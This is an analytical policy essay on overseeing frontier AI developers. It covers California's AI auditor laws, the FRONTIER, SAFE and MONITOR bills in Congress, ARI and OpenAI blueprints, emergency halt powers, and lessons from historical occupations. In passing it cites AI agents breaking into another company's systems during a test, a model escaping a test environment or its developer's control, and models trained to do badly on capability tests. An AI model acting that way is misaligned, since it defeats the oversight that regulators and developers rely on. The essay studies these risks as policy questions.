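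Winter and Bullock find a gap in the whistleblower rules. SB 53 gives special protection to people who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if they are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address those risks. An engineer on another team who learned that colleagues had skipped a safety test might have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report a breach of the law, and skipping the test might not have broken any law.

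They also doubt that states can handle detailed confidential reports securely, and would send those to a federal agency. Singer and colleagues want more incident information to reach the government, and California is currently one of the few governments with a law to collect it. A state with better security and more technical staff would partly satisfy both.

### What California's audit laws enact

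In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that borrow from the idea of private verification. The California Senate Office of Floor Analyses, in *SB 813*, lists Fathom as the source of the first bill. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal. The January 2026 version of the bill would have created a state AI commission much like the one Ball wanted, but the final law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

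Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how the two laws fit together. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) lets the agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations, and applying is voluntary. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) sets minimum rules for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. These auditors must register from 2029. They may not review their own earlier work, and for 12 months they may not assign someone to audit a matter that person was responsible for at the company. Neither law requires developers to have an independent audit, although CBS News described them that way in a headline.

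Developers also gain much less from opting in than they would under Ball's scheme, because SB 813 contains no safe harbour. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers aren't sure what that means, though a court might count the audit in the company's favour. Victims keep their right to sue, but a developer that dislikes outside scrutiny has little reason to accept it.

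OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that California would create a separate regime before national and international standards had settled, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register in 2027 instead of 2029. He also asked for advice by mid-November on stronger steps, such as placing verifiers inside frontier companies and requiring a "kill switch" that government has checked. Even the faster timetable is too slow for the Accord, whose signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, before California has published its criteria.

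### Whether knowledge is any use without power

Critics can object that learning of a danger is of little use to an official who has no power to stop it. Britain's AI Security Institute is in roughly this position. Disclosure also didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, and a law that lets companies write their own frameworks would not have stopped it either.

Governments often have more power than they know how to use. The Commerce Department's export controls, for example, were enough to take two Anthropic models off the market in June, over what the company described as a minor fault. A department with better testers might have asked for a repair instead. Published information can also help people outside government, including customers, journalists and victims who want to sue.

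This reply doesn't address emergencies that existing law doesn't cover. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because governments can abuse them. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish a company over a contract. The danger is real, but without wider powers a well-informed government might have to ask Congress for a new law during a crisis.

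The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House of Representatives, is meant to provide both. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. It would also let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so the secretary could halt or limit a dangerous test before the public saw the model.

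Most of the bill is about gathering information, in line with Winter and Bullock's programme, and the emergency order adds the power they left out. The two parts depend on each other, since a secretary without reports and audits would struggle to tell whether a risk was imminent. It is uncertain whether the bill will pass, because the Democrats won majorities in Congress in November but will have to deal with a Republican president.

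### Whether verifiers would compete to be lenient

If developers can choose their verifier, they may choose the least demanding one. Ball's safeguard is that when the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer the verifier certified loses its safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax verifiers.

A developer's incentive to choose a strict verifier depends on how likely it is to lose the safe harbour and how much that would cost. Suppose a lenient verifier saves the developer $10 million a year but adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that the commission revokes the verifier's licence. The developer does better with a strict verifier only if losing the safe harbour would cost it more than $1 billion ($10 million divided by 0.01). A company that expects few lawsuits, or doubts that the commission would ever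 act, will choose the lenient one.

Doubts about the commission might be justified. With so few American companies at the frontier, one verifier could easily certify half of them, and revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. Officials may hesitate to use it for the same reason companies fear it.

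In California the threat is weaker still, because a developer whose verifier loses its designation has no safe harbour to lose. The state relies more on its independence rules and on the annual reports verifiers must file on their methods and any funding that bears on their independence. These measures address obvious conflicts of interest, but a company can still switch to another verifier, a problem researchers have studied in experiments with auditors in other industries.

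Verifiers will find it hard to stay independent in such a small field. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the Carnegie report's authors, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Neither move is evidence of bias in their earlier work, but verifiers will have to recruit from the same group, many of whom have worked for a developer or may hope to.

### How long a government can wait

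The most serious objection is that the time for action may pass while officials are still learning. Winter and Bullock make a version of this argument themselves, warning that a government that waits until the dangers are obvious to start building capacity will probably be too late. Waiting to legislate carries the same risk. If Congress passes few laws in a normal year, it may not pass a good one in the month after a disaster.

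California's timetable shows how long it can take to learn from verification. A verification organisation files its first annual report at least 12 months after designation. If the agency designated one on the day its criteria are due, the first report would arrive in May 2028 at the earliest. Ball estimated in 2025 that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. On that estimate, an expensive and dangerous capability that only a few companies had when the criteria came out could be within reach of many more by the time legislators read the report.

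Winter and Bullock can reply that a bad law passed quickly may also last for decades, and that the alternative to their programme is often no programme. Disclosure laws have passed in several states, while they see no realistic chance of a moratorium on building data centres. They urge people who want stricter rules to support these measures too, and to keep campaigning for the rest. This advice is reasonable because better reporting makes later rules easier to write, provided that legislators don't stop at disclosure.

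But Winter and Bullock never say how a government would know when to adopt binding rules. Their essay appeared in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. By November, Singer and colleagues wrote that risks once thought hypothetical had become documented concerns, and OpenAI had already asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Supporters of optionality could look at these events and still disagree about whether to adopt binding rules or wait another year for more evidence.

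Their own idea of rules with triggers could solve this problem. Congress could decide now that a developer whose agents break into another company's systems must stop similar tests until an outside evaluator has checked the repair. It could write such a rule without forecasting the technology, and companies that never set off the trigger would face almost no burden. The government would still need enough skilled staff to recognize such a break-in, which took OpenAI itself a week in July.

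## The case for binding government powers now

A third group thinks the events of 2026 already justify binding powers. They want Congress to let officials demand a developer's records and stop a dangerous model, even though the agency that would use those powers is still small. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that the latest voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

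### Why officials need the power to compel

An overseer that can only request information learns most about the companies willing to provide it. A developer with good safety tests has little to lose by sharing them, but one that skipped its tests has a strong reason to decline. A legal duty to disclose would also apply to careless companies, about which officials might otherwise learn almost nothing.

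Disclosure alone doesn't stop a release. Suppose officials find, a week before launch, that a new model can break into hospital networks. They can ask the company to wait, but it would lose customers if its rivals carried on. They can warn the public, but criminals would also learn what the model can do. If officials had the power to stop releases, they wouldn't have to rely on the company's goodwill. The company would also know that its American rivals face the same rule, an assurance Anthropic lacked when it dropped its pledge to pause.

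Fines and lawsuits come too late for the worst harms. AP reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said last year that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly". If he is even roughly right, the public has a strong claim to a say in whether to take that risk. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to any safety regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge, and argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

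People who distrust government also have a reason to support a new power, because the alternative may be an improvised one with fewer limits. Officials already stop models using laws written for other purposes. The Commerce Department used export controls in the Fable case, and ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration now regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A statute could set out when officials may intervene, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal.

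### How bank supervision would apply to AI

The most developed model for such powers comes from banking. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over what to do with it.

Bank supervisors can act before they suspect a breach of the law. They can read internal documents and risk assessments, sit in on meetings and interview employees at all levels. They can examine a new product before customers get it and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They often begin with informal advice and make formal demands only if the bank ignores it.

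Wills would apply this to AI by banning certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computation, unless the developer accepts supervision. Developers would send regular reports, and supervisors could follow up on anything that looked odd. At first, the supervisors might mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also see models that a company uses only internally, which customers and journalists usually cannot see.

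Supervisors of AI developers need discretion because nobody can write a good list of rules for systems that don't exist yet. A fixed rule might require a particular test for hacking ability and become useless when developers start running hundreds of agents together. A supervisor who noticed the change could ask for a different test the same week. Discretion also gives companies a reason to be candid if supervisors go easier on those that report problems early.

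But a company may struggle to know what the law requires if that depends on an official's judgement. Officials may be arbitrary or too harsh. They may also be too deferential, especially if they hope to work for the developer later. Informal pressure is hard to challenge in court because there may be no order to appeal against. And an agency that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for spies.

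Supervision can also fail when officials have plenty of power and information. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The supervisors were able to wait because they had discretion over when to act. A law for AI could reduce this danger by setting deadlines, so that an unresolved safety finding automatically went to a senior official after a few weeks.

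Wills names three practical conditions: supervisors with real technical expertise, a clear scope limited to the most serious risks, and tight security. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the academic article his post draws on, adds that supervision should be used only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision can achieve it. The article concludes that frontier AI meets all three criteria. The last is the most doubtful today, because it depends on people the government has yet to hire.

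Some politicians would borrow more than supervision from banking. A national bank needs a charter before it can open, and Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants AI companies to need one too. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, doesn't define an "AI company". It also covers market power and labour rights, which would make it much harder to pass than a law about dangerous models.

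### Three bills in Congress

By early December Congress had three serious proposals for overseeing frontier developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and followed it with a discussion draft. Also on 19 November, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, summarised a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

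All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them, giving start dates only for SAFE:

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
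| Who may block a model | The commerce secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government (the commerce secretary in the July version) |
| What standard applies | Safety standards set by the government | A licence, with approval before release | No binding federal safety standard |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When powers start | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months | No date given | No date given |

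MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until the government approves it, so a slow agency delays the developer. The July version of FRONTIER lets a release go ahead unless the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a dangerous model could reach the public before a slow agency acts. SAFE lies between them, because models must meet government standards and the secretary can block one that seems unacceptably dangerous. Which default is better depends on how often a new agency would be late and how much harm a bad release could do.

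FRONTIER requires the least of developers. It relies mainly on transparency and outside assessment, and without a binding standard, an assessor could report that a company followed its own safety plan even if the plan was weak. Under the July version's emergency power, however, a company that defied an order could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

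The treatment of state law has changed most. An early draft of FRONTIER would have displaced state laws widely. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state law made it harmful overall. By July, FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November summary would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The sponsors of SAFE also call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

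SAFE also requires tests before a company uses a model internally. A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows why this matters. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it.

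### SAFE's emergency orders and limits on growth

Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

The delay gives the new regulator time to write standards and find evaluators. But Ball estimates that the cost of an AI capability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, it would be about 30 times cheaper after 18 months (10 to the power of 1.5), so the standards might not be ready until many more companies could afford the capability they were meant to control. Hashim calls the delay the bill's biggest problem.

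The early power is useful only if the secretary knows when to use it. In the first 18 months, the secretary would have to rely largely on voluntary tests, outside auditors, whistleblowers and news of incidents. The audits promised under the Accord could provide some of the missing information if companies agreed to send serious findings to the Commerce Department. It would be better to start requiring incident reports at the same time as the emergency orders, since a company needs far less preparation to report a break-in than to meet a new technical standard.

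SAFE's most unusual power addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the work again. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim thinks would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

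Limits on capabilities and limits on computing power would both be hard to design. A limit on capabilities needs a reliable test, and a developer might train a model to do badly on it. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it can miss progress that comes from better methods. If the centre let a developer double its training computation each year, and better methods tripled what the developer got from each unit, the effective increase would be sixfold.

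The oversight requirement may be easier to apply. ARI's blueprint suggests asking whether people can intervene before a system's work enters the wider research process, whether they have enough time and information to check it, and whether the review procedure gives them real control. A company where one engineer approved 10,000 automated changes a day would fail this test, and nobody would need to settle how capable its models were.

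### Blueprints from ARI and OpenAI

ARI's plan is similar to SAFE but contains more checks on the government. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would set minimum standards for each company's safety framework. Companies, researchers and the government's own analysts would contribute, but the regulator would decide. No revision could leave the public with less protection than the previous version.

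Government examiners would do all the testing and inspection at first, partly because ARI sees no healthy market in private verifiers yet. Private bodies could later check whether a developer follows its framework, but the government would always judge whether the framework is good enough. FRONTIER and MONITOR, by contrast, rely on private verifiers from the start. ARI's approach seems safer while the market is small, but it needs skilled examiners sooner.

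ARI would limit the power to stop a model as follows:

1. A senior official named in the law orders a halt to development, internal use or release, and the order takes effect immediately.
2. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
3. If the government does ask, the order stays in force while the court hears the case quickly, but it lapses after a fixed period without a ruling.
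4. To uphold the order, the court needs substantial evidence of severe harm that is happening or about to happen. The losing side can appeal.

The plan would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their AI research they had automated, and to report any major change within four business days. It has no equivalent of SAFE's limit on growth. If the reports showed that research was speeding up dangerously, the regulator could tighten its standards at the next review, though that might be too late. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

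OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, before the Hugging Face attack. It proposes more regulation than one might expect from a developer, including annual outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and penalties for companies that don't comply. It would also make the Commerce Department's testing centre permanent. Once the centre had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release.

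But the centre could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish how it had responded to the findings. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Its plan therefore conflicts with all three bills over both blocking releases and overriding state laws.

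OpenAI's caution about capacity is reasonable, since a compulsory test is of little use if nobody competent can run it. But granting permission automatically when the centre misses a deadline gives companies a reason to welcome an underfunded centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the testing requirement would bind companies only to the extent that the centre has the capacity to enforce it. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

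### Mistakes by an unprepared agency

A new agency will make mistakes. The Fable directive may have been one, if Anthropic was right that the fault was minor. An agency with more power could do more damage. Officials might also clear a dangerous model and give the public false confidence in it.

A mistaken order to stop does less harm if it is short. In the earlier example of a model that broke out of a test environment, a three-month delay deprived the public of 100 units of benefit, so a three-day halt would deprive it of only about 3.3. A faulty release would cause 10,000 units of harm, so the halt would be worthwhile if the chance that the fault remained were above 0.033 per cent and officials could find the fault within those three days. Even the developer's own estimate of that chance, 0.1 per cent, is high enough to justify the halt.

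Three days might be enough to read the logs and repeat the test the model had escaped from, but not to check everything. Officials would then have to release the model or persuade a judge to give them more time. A weak agency might often lose, so court review protects companies from some bad orders but doesn't make up for a lack of experts.

The objection is stronger against licensing. Emergency orders can be rare, but under MONITOR the agency would have to decide on every covered release, and its errors and delays would affect careful companies as well as careless ones. This is a good reason to introduce licensing later than emergency powers, but not a good reason to have neither.

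### Political misuse

Emergency powers are dangerous when a president wants to punish a company. Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks emergency shutdowns and the power to write rules are the easiest provisions for a president to abuse. Anthropic has particular cause to worry because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, four months before the Fable directive.

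Anthropic pitched a draft bill to lawmakers in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model under the bill, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to over 50 people, or of damage above $1 billion. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

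That last clause addresses a weakness in the case for new powers. Limits on emergency orders don't prevent abuse if officials can use export controls instead when a judge refuses an order. But Anthropic's version may protect companies too much. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met the threshold, and a cyberattack could spread widely while lawyers prepared court filings. ARI's arrangement, in which officials can act at once but must soon justify their actions in court, seems a better balance. It would still allow a president to disrupt a launch for three days, so the law should also require officials to publish their reasons once it is safe.

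Supervision needs different protections because much of it consists of conversations rather than orders. Supervisors could keep a record of every request, and an inspector general could check whether they treated similar companies alike.

### Large firms and competition with China

Regulation can favour large companies because compliance takes a larger share of a smaller rival's budget. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. The proposals deal with this mainly by exempting smaller developers. The original FRONTIER Act tied its duties to spending, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that this lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)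 explains that the bill would count affiliates' spending over 36 months, so a large company could not avoid the duties by splitting up.

An exemption doesn't help a company that is about to outgrow it. ARI's threshold of $100 million is a tenth of the $1 billion that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, although they counted research and development as well as training. Duties that rise in steps would be fairer to growing firms. Large companies also have more staff to advise on standards, and might recommend whatever they already do. Giving the regulator the final decision, as ARI's plan does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

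Competition with China is a harder problem because American rules don't bind Chinese developers. How much this matters depends on the government power being considered. A 72-hour stop would make almost no difference to a race measured in months. Incident reports take little effort, and rules against the theft of models would help the United States keep its lead. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the trained parameters of American models. If so, a company that develops quickly without good security may be helping China as well.

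Limits on growth are different because a strict limit that lasted for years could let Chinese developers catch up. It would do little for global safety if they then built the same systems with fewer precautions. SAFE lets the testing centre impose such limits but doesn't require it to. The centre could wait to impose them until China accepted similar ones, or until a developer lost control of automated research and continuing became more dangerous than falling behind.

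### The presidential veto

Any of these bills would probably have to get past President Trump, who has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them, and SAFE has only one Republican sponsor.

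A bill weak enough to win those votes might not achieve much. Wiblin suggests passing the more popular parts separately, perhaps including incident reports, whistleblower protection and kill switches, or attaching them to bills Congress has to pass anyway. Incident reports and a short emergency order would be good candidates because they need the smallest agency. Supporters would have to leave government standards and growth limits for later, which would bring them closer to Winter and Bullock's position than they sound.

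Even if Congress approved these powers, officials might not use them. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will, would decide whether to issue an emergency order. Congress could rely less on that decision by making some stops automatic. ARI's plan does this in part. It would require each developer to state in its safety framework the conditions under which it must stop, and to halt further development or release while a dispute over a safeguard is unresolved.

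## What occupations and new agencies can teach about AI companies

The bills before Congress would give officials power over companies whose work they cannot yet fully check. Military occupiers and United Nations administrators have been in a similar position. They arrived with sweeping legal powers, then found that they needed local ministries, police forces and political parties to get almost anything done, including many they had good reason to distrust. Six cases show the range:

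| Case | Legal basis | Dates | Powers | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (western zones) | Unconditional surrender | 1945–1955 | Allied military governments held supreme authority and at first ruled directly | A West German state formed in 1949, and Allied supervision ended in 1955 |
| Japan | Surrender on Allied terms | 1945–1952 | An American supreme commander gave orders to the Japanese government | A peace treaty restored sovereignty |
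| Bosnia | Dayton peace agreement | From 1995 | An international High Representative oversaw the agreement and, from 1997, could impose laws and dismiss officials | No end date at the start; in 2008 the supervising states tied closure to conditions |
| Kosovo | UN Security Council Resolution 1244 | From 1999 | A UN mission held all legislative and executive power | Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and its own institutions took over most of the work |
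| East Timor | UN Security Council Resolution 1272 | 1999–2002 | A UN mission held all legislative and executive power | Independence in May 2002 |
| Iraq | Law of occupation, which Security Council Resolution 1483 acknowledged | 2003–2004 | The US-led Coalition Provisional Authority held executive, legislative and judicial power | An interim Iraqi government took over in June 2004 |

The Americans began the occupation of Japan with 450,000 troops but knew little of the language or culture. According to David Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004), this forced them to rely heavily on existing political and bureaucratic structures. They also kept the emperor as a symbolic leader, which reduced opposition. An AI overseer with a few dozen technical staff would similarly depend on a developer's engineers.

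This kind of dependence can leave an overseer with authority only on paper. In the early 1990s a peace agreement put Cambodia's civil administration under UN oversight, but the Cambodian government was unwilling to give up real authority. *The UN's Role in Nation-building* (Dobbins 2004) calls the UN's control "largely nominal". A developer could likewise leave a regulator with only nominal control by answering every letter without changing its practices.

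### How often outside authority has worked

Edelstein studied military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars. He counted an occupation as a success if its long-term results, above all for the occupier's own security, justified what the occupier put into it. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) examined whether countries became more democratic after another state had forced out their leader. James Dobbins led a series of studies at RAND, a research institute, on missions that used troops after a conflict to keep the peace and promote democracy. *What Have We Learned About Establishing Internal Security in Nation-Building?* (Jones, Wilson and colleagues, 2005), by another RAND team, covered only internal security.

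| Study | Cases | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelstein | 24 occupations | Long-term results worth the cost | 7 successes, 4 mixed, 13 failures |
| Monten and Downes | 70 forced changes of regime | More democracy | Little gain on average |
| Dobbins (2004) | 16 missions | At peace in 2004 | 11 at peace |
| Jones and colleagues | 9 missions | Internal security | 7 unsuccessful or mixed |
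| RAND (2013) | 20 missions after the Cold War | At peace in 2012 | 16 at peace |

The success rates differ so much partly because the studies define success differently. RAND usually called a country peaceful if fewer than 1,000 people a year died in battle, which is a much lower bar than a stable democracy or a trustworthy police force. The studies also cover different cases. Edelstein's totals include only two of the six cases above, Germany and Japan. He excluded UN administrations because local people often welcome them, and Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq because they were still under way.

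Edelstein argues that an occupation needs years to achieve anything, but the longer it lasts, the more local people resent it and the more the occupier wants to go home. Local people are more patient if they need help rebuilding, if they fear the same enemy as the occupier, and if they believe the occupier will leave. His figures fit the first two conditions well. Of the 13 occupations where people did not need help, 11 failed. All seven occupations with a shared external threat succeeded at least in part, but only one of the other 17 was a full success.

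He also found that modest aims did not help. Only one of the seven occupations that sought just to stop a country from becoming a threat fully succeeded, compared with six of the 17 that also tried to rebuild its politics and economy. At least five of those six date from the end of the Second World War, so their success may have more to do with conditions at that time than with their ambition, and may be weak evidence for an ambitious AI regulator.

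Monten and Downes found that removing a leader while leaving the institutions alone was the least likely way to produce democracy. Their International Security policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (2012), gives the examples of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, where the new leaders depended on foreign support and had little interest in reform. Building new institutions worked better, but only where conditions were already favourable, as in the industrialised economies of Germany and Japan. For an AI company, the equivalent of removing only the leader would be to force out a chief executive and leave the successor with the same investors, rivals and reasons to hurry.

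RAND's 2013 study, *Overcoming Obstacles to Peace*, found that consent mattered a great deal. Of 17 missions that began with a peace agreement and the consent of the warring parties, 16 brought peace. None of the three that began without consent (Somalia, Afghanistan and Iraq) had brought peace by 2012. Outside powers could induce consent, as in Bosnia, where leaders made peace only after NATO bombing and heavy diplomatic pressure.

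The missions did much less to improve government. On a ten-point scale, the average score for political freedom rose by 2.15 over ten years, while the score for government effectiveness rose by 0.61. RAND blames patronage networks, groups of powerful people who reward their followers with jobs and money. These groups often agreed to share power but almost never accepted reforms that limited their own access to it.

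### Administrators who answered to nobody local

Simon Chesterman's *You, the People* (2004) and Richard Caplan's *International Governance of War-Torn Territories* (2005) criticise how little these administrators had to answer to the people they governed. The administrators reported to the Security Council or to foreign governments. In Bosnia, the High Representative could dismiss elected politicians, who had no court to appeal to. In Kosovo, UN staff had immunity from the local courts, and an ombudsperson who investigated complaints against the mission could only make recommendations.

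Such powers were sometimes useful. In 1998, when Bosnia's politicians could not agree on common number plates, the High Representative introduced them, and people could then drive into another group's territory without their plates showing where they came from. But politicians have less reason to compromise when they know that somebody else will make the unpopular decisions, and the administrators were ruling by decree when they were supposed to be teaching democracy.

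Chesterman wants administrators to admit that they hold the final authority, and to become more accountable as they hand it over. He doesn't conclude that local people should have been in charge from the first day. If they could have governed, he argues, the territory would not have needed an outside administration.

In AI oversight, this criticism concerns both the companies and the public. An AI overseer gives orders to companies for the public's benefit, whereas in Kosovo the people who had to obey the UN were also the people it was there to help. The companies already have lawyers, lobbyists and meetings at the White House, so a right of appeal would give them most of the protection they lack. Members of the public cannot appeal against the lack of an inspection, and may not know that none took place. They need published criteria and reports, which the administration's private framework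 for testing models doesn't provide.

### What these studies cannot show

The samples are too small to separate one cause from another. Each of Edelstein's three conditions can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, so there would be only three occupations for each if they were spread evenly. He ran no tests of statistical significance because he had too few cases. In Germany and Japan, nearly everything favourable came together: total defeat, an industrial economy, a shared fear of the Soviet Union, and an occupier willing to stay for years. We therefore can't tell from these two cases which factor mattered most.

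Easier cases can also make an institution look more skilful than it is. Dobbins reports that seven of eight UN-led missions left a country at peace, compared with four of eight led by the United States, though his table marks Sierra Leone as not at peace, which would make the UN's total six. He suggests that the UN may have learned more from its mistakes, that the American cases may have been harder, or that a different choice of cases might have given a different result.

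Differences in the difficulty of the missions could alone produce roughly the gap Dobbins found. Suppose, hypothetically, that the two organisations are equally good, and that each succeeds in 90 per cent of easy missions and 30 per cent of hard ones. An organisation with seven easy missions and one hard one should expect 6.6 successes, while one with two easy missions and six hard ones should expect 3.6.

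RAND's later study offers some evidence against this explanation. It estimated the risk of renewed civil war at the start of each mission and found no strong link between that risk and whether peace lasted. Bosnia had the highest estimated risk and stayed at peace. But warring parties who agree to a mission may already want to stop fighting, so the finding about consent could still partly reflect easier cases. The White House Accord raises the same problem. If all six signatories keep their promises, we will learn little about how a developer that refused to sign would behave.

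Monten and Downes tried to deal with selection by comparing countries that had similar conditions before an intervention. In the full data, efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive link with democracy. According to Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, the link was weaker in the matched comparison, significant only at the 10 per cent level. (If such efforts made no difference, a link that strong would still appear by chance up to one time in ten.)

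Peceny accepts the matching but questions the sample, because it includes only cases in which an outside power removed a leader. It leaves out failed attempts to overthrow a government, as well as settlements such as Dayton, some of which ended in democracy. He suspects that adding both kinds of case would not change the overall result much, but he cannot be sure.

Dobbins had also been a special envoy for Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan, so he was partly assessing work he had taken part in. His experience helps him explain what went wrong, but it is also a reason to check his favourable judgements against studies by people with less at stake.

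### How AI developers differ from occupied territories

An American regulator must follow laws that an occupier could rewrite. A developer can ask a judge to block an order, lobby Congress to change the statute, and keep operating in the meantime unless the law says otherwise. These options make it easier to correct bad orders, but they also delay the enforcement of good ones. General MacArthur's results from instructing Japanese ministries are therefore a poor guide to what a commerce secretary could achieve by writing to OpenAI.

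Many Germans and Japanese accepted occupation after losing World War II because their old governments had ruined their countries and they needed help to rebuild. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are rich and growing, and investors are eager to give them more money. By Edelstein's first condition, they resemble the 13 occupied populations that did not need help. Officials would have to offer them something else, such as protection against spies or an assurance that their rivals must follow the same rules.

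A common enemy might also help. Developers and the administration both worry about China, and in Edelstein's cases a shared fear gave the occupier time to work. But that fear also changed what the occupier wanted. Edelstein notes that the United States was at first inclined to limit German and Japanese industrial power, then encouraged industry once the Cold War began. By 1949 it had also given up on removing former Nazis from office. American officials who see developers mainly as an asset against China may likewise lose interest in correcting them.

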